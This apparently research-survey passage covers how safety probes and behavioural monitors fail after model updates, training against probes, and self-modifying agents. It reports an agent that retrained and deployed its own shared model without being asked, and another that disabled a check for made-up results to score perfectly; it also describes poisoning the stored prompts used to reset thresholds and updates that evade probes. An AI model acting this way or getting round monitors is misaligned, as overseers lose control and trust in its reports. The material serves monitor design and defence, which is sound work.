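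Duan repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones. The unchanged probe is then applied to A·h instead of the new activation h. Like the rotation McCann fitted between two versions of Pythia, this requires a copy of the old model. Of 216 combinations, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since recovering half the lost AUC or reaching any AUC above 0.70 counted as a repair, but most results were much better. The personal-information monitor's AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

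### When the threshold moves and the ranking does not

In November 2026, Shire and Kim measured how often an unchanged threshold raises false alarms after an update, which Duan had not done. They used 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe on the older model to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold so that 1 per cent of benign prompts raised an alarm, and applied both unchanged to the newer model.

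The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests that mostly involved updates turning a base model into one that follows instructions. In another nine tests, mostly of later updates to models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two sets of tests also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

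False alarms rose most when Mistral-7B became an instruction-following model, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent of benign prompts, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. The probe also caught 79 per cent of harmful prompts, up from 40. After a later Mistral update, false alarms nearly vanished, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74 to 37 per cent. An operator might welcome the drop in false alarms without realising that the probe was missing most of the harmful prompts. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes was out of date.

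Most of the changes in the false-alarm rate followed from shifts in the mean and spread of the benign scores. If these scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1 per cent of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If every score rises by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 9 per cent of the scores exceed it. If the spread also grows by a fifth, about 13 per cent do. Shire and Kim tested this kind of calculation on 63 cases they had set aside, and it came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90 per cent of them.

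They turned the same idea into a check that needs only stored benign prompts. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, their check flagged 92 per cent of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2 per cent for a check based on Duan's AUC criteria. It cleared 90 per cent of the remaining cases. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as their check.

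These results seem to conflict with *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), which concludes that old probes can be reused. Tsatsos applied probes from base models to their successors. In the successors trained by distillation, the safety direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by about 0.01 at most.

Both findings can be true of the same probe. After a rotation of 30 degrees, a monitor that used to measure p measures 0.87p + 0.5q, where q is the activity along a perpendicular direction. Suppose q is close to 3 on every input, which adds about 1.5 to every score. Two benign inputs that scored −2 and −1 now score about −0.2 and 0.6, and two harmful inputs that scored 1 and 2 now score about 2.4 and 3.2. The ranking is still perfect, so someone judging by AUC would keep the probe, but one of the benign inputs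 now exceeds the threshold of 0. Tsatsos's results show signs of this too, since, as Shire and Kim point out, the transferred probes flagged more of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous when Tsatsos used them at their default threshold.

Estimates of how much fine-tuning damages the ranking also differ. The median loss of AUC was about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim leave the difference unexplained, since the two studies used different models, data and amounts of training. The choice of layer may explain part of it. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, whereas Shire and Kim report the layer that worked best before the update. At other layers in their released models, the AUC fell by up to 0.11.

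In the same fine-tuning experiments, safety training disturbed the safety probe more than general training did. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, the false-positive rate was over five times further from its target (on a logarithmic scale) than after training on general instructions. Shire and Kim think safety training moves benign prompts towards the side of the probe that signals harm. They trained only one model on each data set, but the result is a reason to recheck monitors even after an update meant to make the model safer.

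### What each repair restores

The obvious repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and set the new threshold so that 1 per cent of them scored above it. In the nine tests where they tried this, the false-positive rate returned to within 2 per cent of its target. The reset does not restore the probe's lost ability to detect harmful prompts. After the first Mistral update, the reset probe caught 35 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent before the update. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a partial recovery from the same kind of reset, using 100 benign prompts, on a model that a small amount of fine-tuning had compromised.

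Duan's matrix can restore the ranking but leave the threshold wrong. In Shire and Kim's tests, a general linear map left the false-positive rate off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 27 cases, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections did so in 13. A map that matches the two models' activations more closely is not necessarily better. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) used unlabelled text to transfer probes across 30 pairs of models. More flexible maps fitted that text better, but the probes that transferred best were the simplest, built from the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

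An attacker can also target the stored prompts. If the reset allows 1 per cent of 1,000 prompts to exceed the threshold, and ten high-scoring harmful prompts have been slipped into the file, those ten will be the only ones above it. The threshold then sits above every benign prompt and nearly every harmful one. With ten such prompts in the file, Shire and Kim's probes caught at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts.

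Testing the probe on benign prompts cannot show whether it still detects harm. Shire and Kim trained an update to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, the attack succeeded in three of five runs without triggering either the AUC check or the check on benign scores. Testing on a small secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed every successful attack, but they designed this test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker had tried to evade it.

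### Training a model against its own monitor

A developer can use a probe to train the model, rewarding it for activations that the probe scores as harmless. Critics worry that the model will learn to evade the probe while keeping the harmful behaviour. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique".

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with three ways of treating the probe. The experimenters used two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. At each step the model wrote answers, the probe scored the activations behind each token, and training reduced the average of

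max(0, 1 + s)

where a positive score s indicates harm. This penalty is zero once the score is −1 or lower. A second penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

When the experimenters held the probe fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The scores of harmful and benign text had moved down together. In the example with harmful scores of 1 and 2, subtracting 3 from every score makes them −2 and −1, which removes the penalty without making any answer safer. The two kinds of text were still easy to tell apart, but the fixed threshold was now too high.

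In another version, the experimenters refitted the probe after every training step, starting from its previous weights and running a fixed set of labelled texts through the changed model. Lowering every score no longer helped the model, because the refitted boundary moved down too. To reduce the penalty, the model had to produce answers whose activations looked less like those of harmful text. Harmful answers became much less common, and the models kept most of their general ability. Retraining the probe from scratch after every step gave similar results.

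The table shows how well a new linear probe, trained after the experiment, could separate harmful from benign text.

| Probe during training | Harmful answers | New probe's AUC, Mistral | New probe's AUC, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training against a probe | Original level | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Held fixed | Stayed high | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continually updated | Fell substantially | 0.87 | 0.90 |
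| Retrained from scratch | Fell substantially | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training against a fixed probe made that probe useless, but a new probe still worked, so the models could still be monitored in that sense. When the experimenters retrained the probe from scratch at every step, some later layers became harder to read. The updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees within 50 training steps, so a monitor can quickly go out of date when training acts on what it measures.

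This evidence for monitorability has limits. The new probes classified held-out texts from the original data set, not answers that the trained models wrote. A model may still distinguish harmful from harmless text that it reads but represent its own harmful answers differently. Shire and Kim also cite experiments in which fine-tuning taught a model to evade unseen monitors whenever a trigger was present. The training tested here was short and did not aim to teach that kind of evasion.

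The change in behaviour was also not quite what a developer would want, because the models almost never refused outright. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. Training against probes for dishonesty worked better. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and its answers stayed coherent.

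### Measuring behaviour instead

Developers can avoid the problem of shifting activations by testing the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) treats such a test as a measuring device with a stated precision. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. Published studies often report that the rate of bad behaviour rose from, say, 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, without showing how much the results of two tests of the same model would differ.

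Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model turns down resources and powers its task does not need) and 30 about accepting oversight, each in six wordings. Kaplan also added 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Another language model classified each answer as aligned or not. The main model tested was Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers.

For the null test, every version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

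To see whether the test detects real changes, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers. Kaplan compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The smallest drift the test would detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned first, and roughly 6 to 11 when it did not or for Llama 3.1 8B. On the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting an 8-point limit to 5 points would take 30 × (8/5)², or about 77 questions instead of 30. A better classifier would help little, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

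The table shows how far Qwen's self-interest answers drifted at each dose. The last row gives a reading of power-seeking from Qwen's activations, as a share of its shift at the highest dose.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift with reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift with reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
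| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

A model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice seemed unchanged when tested with reasoning on, but gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference. Kaplan found little sign that the model formed bad intentions while reasoning and then concealed them, and suggests that reasoning may restore the effect of the original safety training. An operator who tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could therefore release behaviour that the test never showed.

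The internal reading picked up the change, but it also responded to harmless training. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the reading about twice as much as the harmful content's additional effect. A developer who saw only the internal reading could not have told harmful training from harmless training without a matched harmless fine-tune for comparison.

The test covers only the dispositions someone thought to include. In a preliminary run over seven of them, the combined score changed by no more than the noise, although self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. A model that recognises the test could also behave better during it. Kaplan's questions did look like tests, but the most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others. The drift was deliberately induced in two small models, so it is unclear whether the results apply to ordinary updates of larger ones.

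### When the model changes faster than its monitors

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications for *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead. Shire and Kim's check on benign scores is one such substitute, and they showed that it can miss a targeted attack.

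Refitting a probe properly takes labelled examples, and whether existing labels stay correct after a model update depends on what they describe. A text labelled as containing bomb-making instructions still contains them after the update, so a developer can run the same text through every new version. But whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believed when it gave the answer, and an update can change that belief. The developer then has to collect and label new answers.

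The classifier used to judge the models' answers must also be accurate, or at least consistent. Kaplan's classifier recognised only 77 per cent of known harmful medical answers, but its errors largely cancelled because it judged the old and new models the same way. They would not cancel if the developer replaced the classifier at the same time as the model.

Later versions of a model are not necessarily harder to monitor. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that training OLMo-3 to follow instructions and preferences lowered the error of newly fitted truth probes, regardless of how many labels the probes were fitted on. Some monitors keep working through long periods of training without being refitted. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict a model's performance rather than its safety. One type still had an AUC of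 about 0.74 after more than two million further training steps. Another type stopped working because it depended on particular weights that training had changed.

Lack of time hinders simple repairs less than thorough ones. Even with Composer's five-hour releases, a developer could automatically run 1,000 benign prompts through each version and reset the monitor's threshold. Kaplan's method is harder to apply to a product that trains on live use, because it needs a matched set of harmless training data, which the developer doesn't have.

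Frequent automatic repair can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a probe's benign scores have a mean of 0 and its harmful scores a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold with a 1 per cent false-positive rate catches 75 per cent of harmful inputs. After ten updates that each lower the harmful mean by 0.1, it catches only 37 per cent. The false-positive rate stays at 1 per cent, and no single update lowers the AUC by more than 0.01, far less than Duan's limit of 0.05. Behavioural tests have the same problem. If each release drifts by half a point and the test can't detect changes smaller than 3 points, comparing each version with the previous one will probably never raise an alarm, even though the total drift after twenty releases is 10 points. The developer has to compare each new version with a fixed early one, which means keeping that model, its test results and a set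 of labelled harmful prompts.

A model that trains while it reads leaves no time to recheck a monitor after each update. In Tandon and colleagues' model, a probe could still work in the fixed blocks that come before the changing ones, and its threshold would stay valid. But the probe would measure only the processing done before the text reached the changing blocks. A supervisor would have to check the output to find out what those blocks did with the text.

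## Agents that retrain or rewrite themselves

In the cases so far, a developer ordered each update or a fixed rule triggered it, as in the memories that change at every input. In an experiment that the security firm Irregular published in September 2026, a coding agent decided by itself to retrain the model it ran on. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing programs.

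### A repair that changed the repairer

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system that used one open-weights model (one whose weights can be downloaded) in two roles. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both instances loaded their weights from the same saved copy.

The application translated plain requests, such as "add rating minus 1.09 as a new column", into commands in kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. At first it got none of the test queries right, so any later success had to come from the agent's work. The fault was also deeper than most, since many broken applications work some of the time and an engineer can often fix them without teaching the model anything new.

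Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent could edit the application's code, but it also had access to the model's weights and to tools for training and deploying a new model. It traced the wrong answers to the shared model, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version in its place. The application then ran on the new weights, as would every future instance of the coding agent.

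Agents proposed fine-tuning as a repair more often when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less often when the application offered another clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they completed the full update less reliably.

That unreliability offers some protection, though probably not for long. An update takes several steps, such as collecting data, training, testing and deploying, and a failure at any of them can stop it. An agent that succeeds at each of four steps 80 per cent of the time finishes about 41 per cent of its updates, while one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time finishes about 81 per cent. A modest improvement in the agent can therefore make completed updates routine.

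### Two roles joined by their weights

In Irregular's system, the coding agent and the application it maintained shared all their weights, so they were a single module during training. A bad repair could therefore harm the agent as well as the application. An engineer could reasonably miss this risk when looking at a diagram of the system, which would show the two as separate boxes with an arrow from the agent to the application's code.

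In the toy system, the application's output is y1 = a·s·x and the coding agent's is y2 = b·s·x, where a is the application's own code and s is the shared model. If the application's output has to grow by half, the agent can multiply either a or s by 1.5, but changing s also changes everything the agent does. A test of the application cannot distinguish the two changes, so an agent that checks its work only on kelp queries has no reason to prefer changing a.

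The problem can compound when the changed agent makes the next repair. Suppose the agent's outputs now scale with s, so that when it tries to correct s, it moves s by the gap from the required value multiplied by s. If s starts at 1 and the required value is 1.5, the first correction is exact. If the required value then rises to 1.8, the gap is 0.3 but the agent moves s by 0.45, to 1.95. The next two repairs take s to 1.66 and then 1.89, so it settles slowly. If the required value is 2.2, s never settles and ends up alternating between about 1.64 and 2.56. An agent running on a frozen copy of the original model would get each correction right in one step. Real agents' errors are less regular, but the example shows why testing the application after each repair is not enough when the agent making the repairs changes too.

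Irregular demonstrated two side effects of retraining. The retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the model.

Retraining a shared model undermines the most reliable control in Drexler's proposal, which was to limit what a component knows by limiting the information that reaches it. Suppose a company lets its coding agent read customer records but keeps them from a public chatbot. The chatbot has no permission to open the files, and its request log would have no record of it doing so. If the two share a model and the agent trains that model on data containing the records, the chatbot can reveal them without opening the files, even though the file permissions still work.

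The lost refusal resembles the weakened refusals that Antonelli and colleagues found, but their models returned to normal after each answer. Irregular's agent deployed the changed model, so the change would last until somebody noticed it and restored the old model.

The simplest structural remedy is to give each role its own copy of the weights, but this takes more memory. Another option, which needs less memory, is to freeze the shared model and train a small LoRA adapter that only the application loads. The adapter could still absorb private information or weaken the application's refusals, but the coding agent and the company's other services would not change.

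### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Irregular's agent improvised its update, but *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a system designed for self-updating. In SEAL, a model learns to write the data that will change its weights.

The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which might be a list of statements that follow from the passage. It can also choose some training settings, such as the learning rate. A fixed program fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the text again. Reinforcement learning gradually trains the model to write self-edits that lead to better answers.

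The experimenters tested this on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passage itself, and 47.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the self-edits it had learned to write. Its own data also worked slightly better than data written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. A model may have some advantage in preparing material for itself, but a small gap on one test is weak evidence.

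SEAL did not solve forgetting. As the model accumulated self-edits, it got worse at answering questions about earlier passages, though it did not collapse altogether. Part of the cause is the reward, which measures only how well the model answers questions about the new passage, so a self-edit is not penalized for overwriting an earlier one. A developer could add old questions to the reward, but would then have to store them and run more tests as the number of edits grew.

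The model in SEAL also had little freedom. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on SEAL, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure meant to modify the system running it so that it does better at a task. Such a procedure could gather data, change how the model produces answers, or rewrite the software around the model. In both studies, though, the model controlled only the training data and settings, and a program it could not alter carried out the update. Irregular's agent came closer to this broad definition because it chose between changing the software and changing the model, then deployed the result.

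### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code, including its tools and the instructions it gives its language model, while the model itself stays fixed. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it uses a test in place of the proof.

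The system begins with one simple coding agent. In each round, a fixed program selects agents from an archive, and each selected agent modifies its own code to produce a new one. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, the program adds it to the archive with its score and a record of its parent. Otherwise, the program discards it. Weaker agents can stay in the archive because a change that does little at first may become useful after a later change.

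The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, and the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Newer models with ordinary agent software have long since passed 50 per cent on SWE-bench, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step in which the agent produced several solutions and compared them.

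The experimenters also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification and never changed itself. That version also improved, but less. This result supports Drexler's argument that improvement does not require self-modification, but it also suggests that self-modification had some advantage on these tasks.

A separate experiment tried to stop agents from making up results for tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by disabling part of the check for made-up results. The experimenters could find the change because the archive held the code of that agent and its ancestors.

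The archive was useful for this because the underlying language model did not change and the agents could not modify the program that selected parents and maintained the archive. With the model fixed, differences between a parent and its child came from the code or from chance. Some other systems do not have the second restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the modification procedure itself editable. This allows a wider search, but if an agent can also edit the code that records its ancestry, a reviewer can no longer assume the record is accurate. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience, so a list of parents alone may not explain where an improvement came from.

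The separation between code and weights is also weakening. In November 2026, doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* described an agent that works inside another network's training run. Using tools it builds itself, the agent reads the network's internal state, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture while training continues. These changes could disable monitors outright. If the agent widens a layer from 1,000 neurons to 1,200, an old probe with 1,000 weights cannot read the whole layer, and an engineer has to build a new one.

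### What a reviewer can read

The blog post *It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026) describes a small example of a readable change. An agent had to add tests for two functions in the file that handles its own modification, and it finished in 56 seconds. The record of the change lists three files, with 97 lines added and 2 removed.

The two removed lines matter more than their number suggests because they had kept the functions private, so other parts of the program could not call them. The agent made the functions public so that its tests could reach them. This was reasonable, but it weakened Parnas's information hiding, since other code can now depend on functions that used to be internal. In the record, the change is one deleted hyphen in each line. A reviewer who knows the programming language can see it, ask whether it was necessary, and restore the hyphens without changing anything else.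 Another language model reviewed the change and approved it with high confidence.

When code controls a language model, reading the code is not enough to predict what the model will do. If an agent adds "check your work twice" to its instructions, a reviewer can read the new sentence but has to run the new agent to see how the model responds. The code record lists every change, so the reviewer at least knows which behaviour to test first.

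A record of changed weights can be just as complete and still explain almost nothing. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed about 128,000 of the 800 million weights (0.016 per cent) in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Qwen's score on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, which looked like a large gain in mathematical ability.

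The edit seems to have raised the score mainly by stopping the model from repeating itself. Before the edit, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93 per cent of the problems, and afterwards it did so on 33.1 per cent. In an independent test with the model's long reasoning mode switched off, which is the default setting, the unedited version scored between 44 and 52 per cent. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely repeats itself in this way, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. A reviewer would have had little chance of working this out from the full list of 128,000 changes, and it took a test of the unedited model under different settings to show it.

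Training examples are easier to review than weights but harder to review than code. A reviewer can read SEAL's self-edits and reject one that contains a false statement or a customer's address. But the examples do not show what the model will forget, and experiments on subliminal learning suggest that they may not show everything it will learn. When an agent writes training data for its own model, the files and instructions it has just read could influence that data, as the instruction to love cats influenced the teacher's data in those experiments. The effect is sensitive to the details of training, so this is a reason to test the resulting model rather than evidence that private files will leak this way.

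| What changed | What a reviewer can read | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Every altered line and the agent's ancestry | Reverse the lines or return to an ancestor |
| Weights, in SEAL | The examples and training settings | Retrain from the old weights without the unwanted examples |
| Weights, in Irregular's system | The data and training script, if the agent kept them | Restore the old model for every role |
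| Weights, in Astra's edit | The position and size of each change | Put back the old numbers |

Undoing a change to the weights also gets harder with time. Restoring the old weights fully undoes the change if nothing else has changed since. But if the developer has trained the model again, the later training may depend on the edit. In the toy system, for example, the second task adapted to the new value of s, so restoring the old value would have made it wrong again.

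### The case for allowing repairs

Irregular's agent correctly found the cause of its problem, which was that the model did not know about kelp. Fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model something new. The alternative is often to put a manual into every prompt, which uses computation on every request and may not work as well. Companies run their own open-weights models to save money and keep control of their data, but many have no staff who train models. An agent that could do the training would help them, as well as the hospitals and engineering departments that Drexler thought had the expertise to train good specialists.

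Agents can also repair faults that people overlook. The blogger jdsemrau, in *Meta's Hyperagents & Self-Correcting Agents*, describes an investment tool in which one agent could run tests but had no access to the code. When it reported a problem, the owner passed the report to a coding agent, which found that a formula counted the invested capital twice, corrected it and reran the calculation. Keeping the two agents separate and having the coding agent act only at a person's request preserved most of the benefit of automatic repair, and the owner could check the changed formula by hand.

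Irregular argues that training and deployment may each be legitimate, but that together they can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model at all, and on how the resulting model is evaluated and approved, rather than a ban on agents training models. An agent allowed to fix an application would then need separate permission to retrain the underlying model, and further approval to deploy the result.

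The evaluation has to cover every role that shares the weights, so somebody has to keep a list of those roles. Irregular's system would need tests of the coding agent and of the refusals that each service relies on, as well as a test on kelp queries. Information the model has absorbed is harder to test for, because a tester has to know what to ask. A log of the files the agent read and the examples it trained on would narrow the search. A developer could also place unique false records among the private files beforehand, then check whether the new model can reproduce them.

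A reviewer that approves updates to a shared model should not run on that model. If it does, the first approved update also changes the reviewer, and a reviewer that has stopped refusing some kind of request may not flag a successor that also fails to refuse it. Running the reviewer on an older, frozen version avoids this.

An agent that can write to the file holding a model's weights can alter the model with ordinary programming tools, so taking away its training tools would not be enough to prevent changes. Astra changed Qwen by editing chosen weights directly, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that language models can also edit their own, though only at scale. The safer default is to let agents read or copy the file, but allow only a separate process that they cannot edit to change the deployed version.

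## Limits on change set in advance: proofs and product rules

When a model changes every few hours, reviewing each version before release becomes impractical. An alternative is to approve a range of changes in advance and allow any update within it. Someone must then show that the model will behave acceptably anywhere in that range, which no amount of testing on the current model can establish.

### What tests of the current model miss

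*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) studies black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. It starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question and an answer the model must not give. A model is statically aligned if it produces none of these pairs, and robustly aligned for a particular set of training data if it still produces none after one step of gradient descent on that data. The paper proves that, under some mild conditions, a model can be statically aligned but not robustly aligned, and that no black-box test can distinguish such a model from a robustly aligned one, even with unlimited questions.

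The toy system with outputs y1 = a·s·x and y2 = b·s·x shows why. In one copy, a, b and s are all 1. In another, s is 0.1 and both a and b are 10. Both copies return x on both tasks, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Each copy then takes one training step on the first task, with an input of 1, a target of 1.1, a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. In the first copy, s rises to 1.01 and y2 grows by 1 per cent. In the second, the gradient for s is ten times as large because a is ten times as large, so s rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and y2 doubles. If doubling y2 is forbidden, the second copy passes every test before the update but fails right after it.

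The proof does the same thing with matrices. It takes the last part of a network, splits it into two layers W₁ and W₂, and inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

W₂W₁x = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x

The two sides are equal for every x, but the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights, so A changes what a training step does. With at least two hidden units, some A makes the updated model give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen question.

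The full proof assumes that a robustly aligned network exists and that a simple network can approximate it closely. It uses one training step that changes only the last two layers, with squared error as the loss, though Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to other common losses. The model must also make some error on the training data, or the step would change nothing. The forbidden question's internal representation must overlap with the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by its error, and the two must not point along the same line after the first of the trained layers. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way grows with the number of hidden units.

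Fragile models therefore exist, and output tests cannot rule them out, but the theorem doesn't show how common they are. Bakman and colleagues go too far when they conclude that fragility is "unavoidable under overparameterization", because their own proof starts from a robust model. Two kinds of check are still possible. Someone who could read the second copy's parameters would see that s is unusually small and b unusually large. A developer could also apply the planned update to a spare copy and test the result, though this covers only that update.

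Bakman and colleagues trained two language models, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, to behave well until an update. The models passed tests of safety, honesty and privacy, then failed badly after one training step on a few ordinary instructions. Other sets of instructions mostly had the same effect, but mathematics problems usually did not. The unmodified models stayed stable throughout. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme fragility.

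Ordinary training does cause damage, though it is milder. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, 2.1 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. Afterwards, the success rate was 12.7 per cent with randomly selected examples, 18.4 per cent with those that had the largest gradients, and 5.8 per cent with those whose gradients were near the median. Choosing the data carefully therefore reduces the damage but does not set a limit on it.

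Bach and colleagues also use the safety basin, the connected region of weights around an aligned model in which the model stays safe. To measure it, they move the weights in 100 random directions and record how often attacks succeed. Earlier work had found that safety barely changes as the weights move within a basin, then collapses suddenly at the edge. The basin is therefore a natural candidate for a range of permitted change, provided someone can locate the edge.

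### Certifying a region of weights

Testing random changes is a poor way to find how far a model's weights can move before its answer becomes wrong. Suppose a classifier has weights (2, −1) and answers correctly as long as its score is above zero. On the input (1, 1) it scores 1. If each weight can move by up to 0.3, the score is lowest when both fall by 0.3, which leaves 0.4, so the answer is guaranteed to stay correct. If each can move by up to 0.6, the score can fall to −0.2, and the answer is no longer guaranteed. But random changes of up to 0.6 would produce a failure only about once in 72 attempts, because the two weights must fall by a total of at least 1 out of a possible 1.2. With thousands of weights, a random change is far less likely to come near the worst case.

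Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate the worst case instead. They look for a connected region T of weights, containing the current ones, such that for every set of weights θ′ in T

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ

Here φ measures how badly the model does on an input x with correct answer y, E is the average over the task, and δ is the worst average the developer will accept. The simplest region is a box that gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. After each training step, the developer moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one.

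In the example, with a limit of 0.3, an update to (1.5, −0.9) would become (1.7, −0.9). The original update would also have been safe, since its score of 0.6 is above zero, but the box excludes it because the rule limits each weight separately.

The guarantee holds for any training data and any algorithm, because it depends only on where the weights end up. It therefore solves the problem of the two toy copies. Suppose y2 must stay at or below 1.5 times the input, and b is fixed. In the ordinary copy, s can rise by 0.5, but in the fragile copy it can rise by only 0.05, so the limit stops the dangerous step at s = 0.15. Calculating the limit from the weights reveals a difference between the copies that no test of the outputs could find. The stability proof for NASA's F-15 bounded the tracking error and the size of the weights, whereas this one bounds the model's performance on a task the developer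 has specified.

### How large a region and how large a model

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a box using interval bound propagation. At each layer, the method calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron could have, given the permitted weights and the ranges from the previous layer. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally. But the ranges become too wide over successive layers, because the method doesn't account for some values depending on each other.

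For example, suppose a hidden value h lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The next layer computes 2h and h, and the one after subtracts the second from the first. The true result is h, which lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The interval method treats the two values as independent, so it allows for 1.4 − 1.3 at one extreme and 2.6 − 0.7 at the other, and reports a range of 0.1 to 1.9, three times as wide as it should be. In a deep network, ranges that start in the early layers can widen many times, so the method may have to freeze those layers almost completely to certify anything.

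The search for a box alternates between enlarging it and penalising it when the worst case exceeds δ. The largest box was not the most useful, because as the search continued it gave more and more room to weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed nearly fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore saved boxes from earlier in the search. On handwritten digits, accuracy on a second task was 20 per cent with an ordinary box. It rose to 39 per cent when they used data from the first task to decide which weights needed room, and to 73 per cent when they used a sample of data from the second task. The results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that the method works much better when a developer knows roughly what the model will have to learn.

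A further margin is necessary because φ is measured on a finite set of test examples. If the measure lies between 0 and 1, as accuracy does, and the examples are independent random draws from the task, the margin for a confidence of 1 − β with N examples is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

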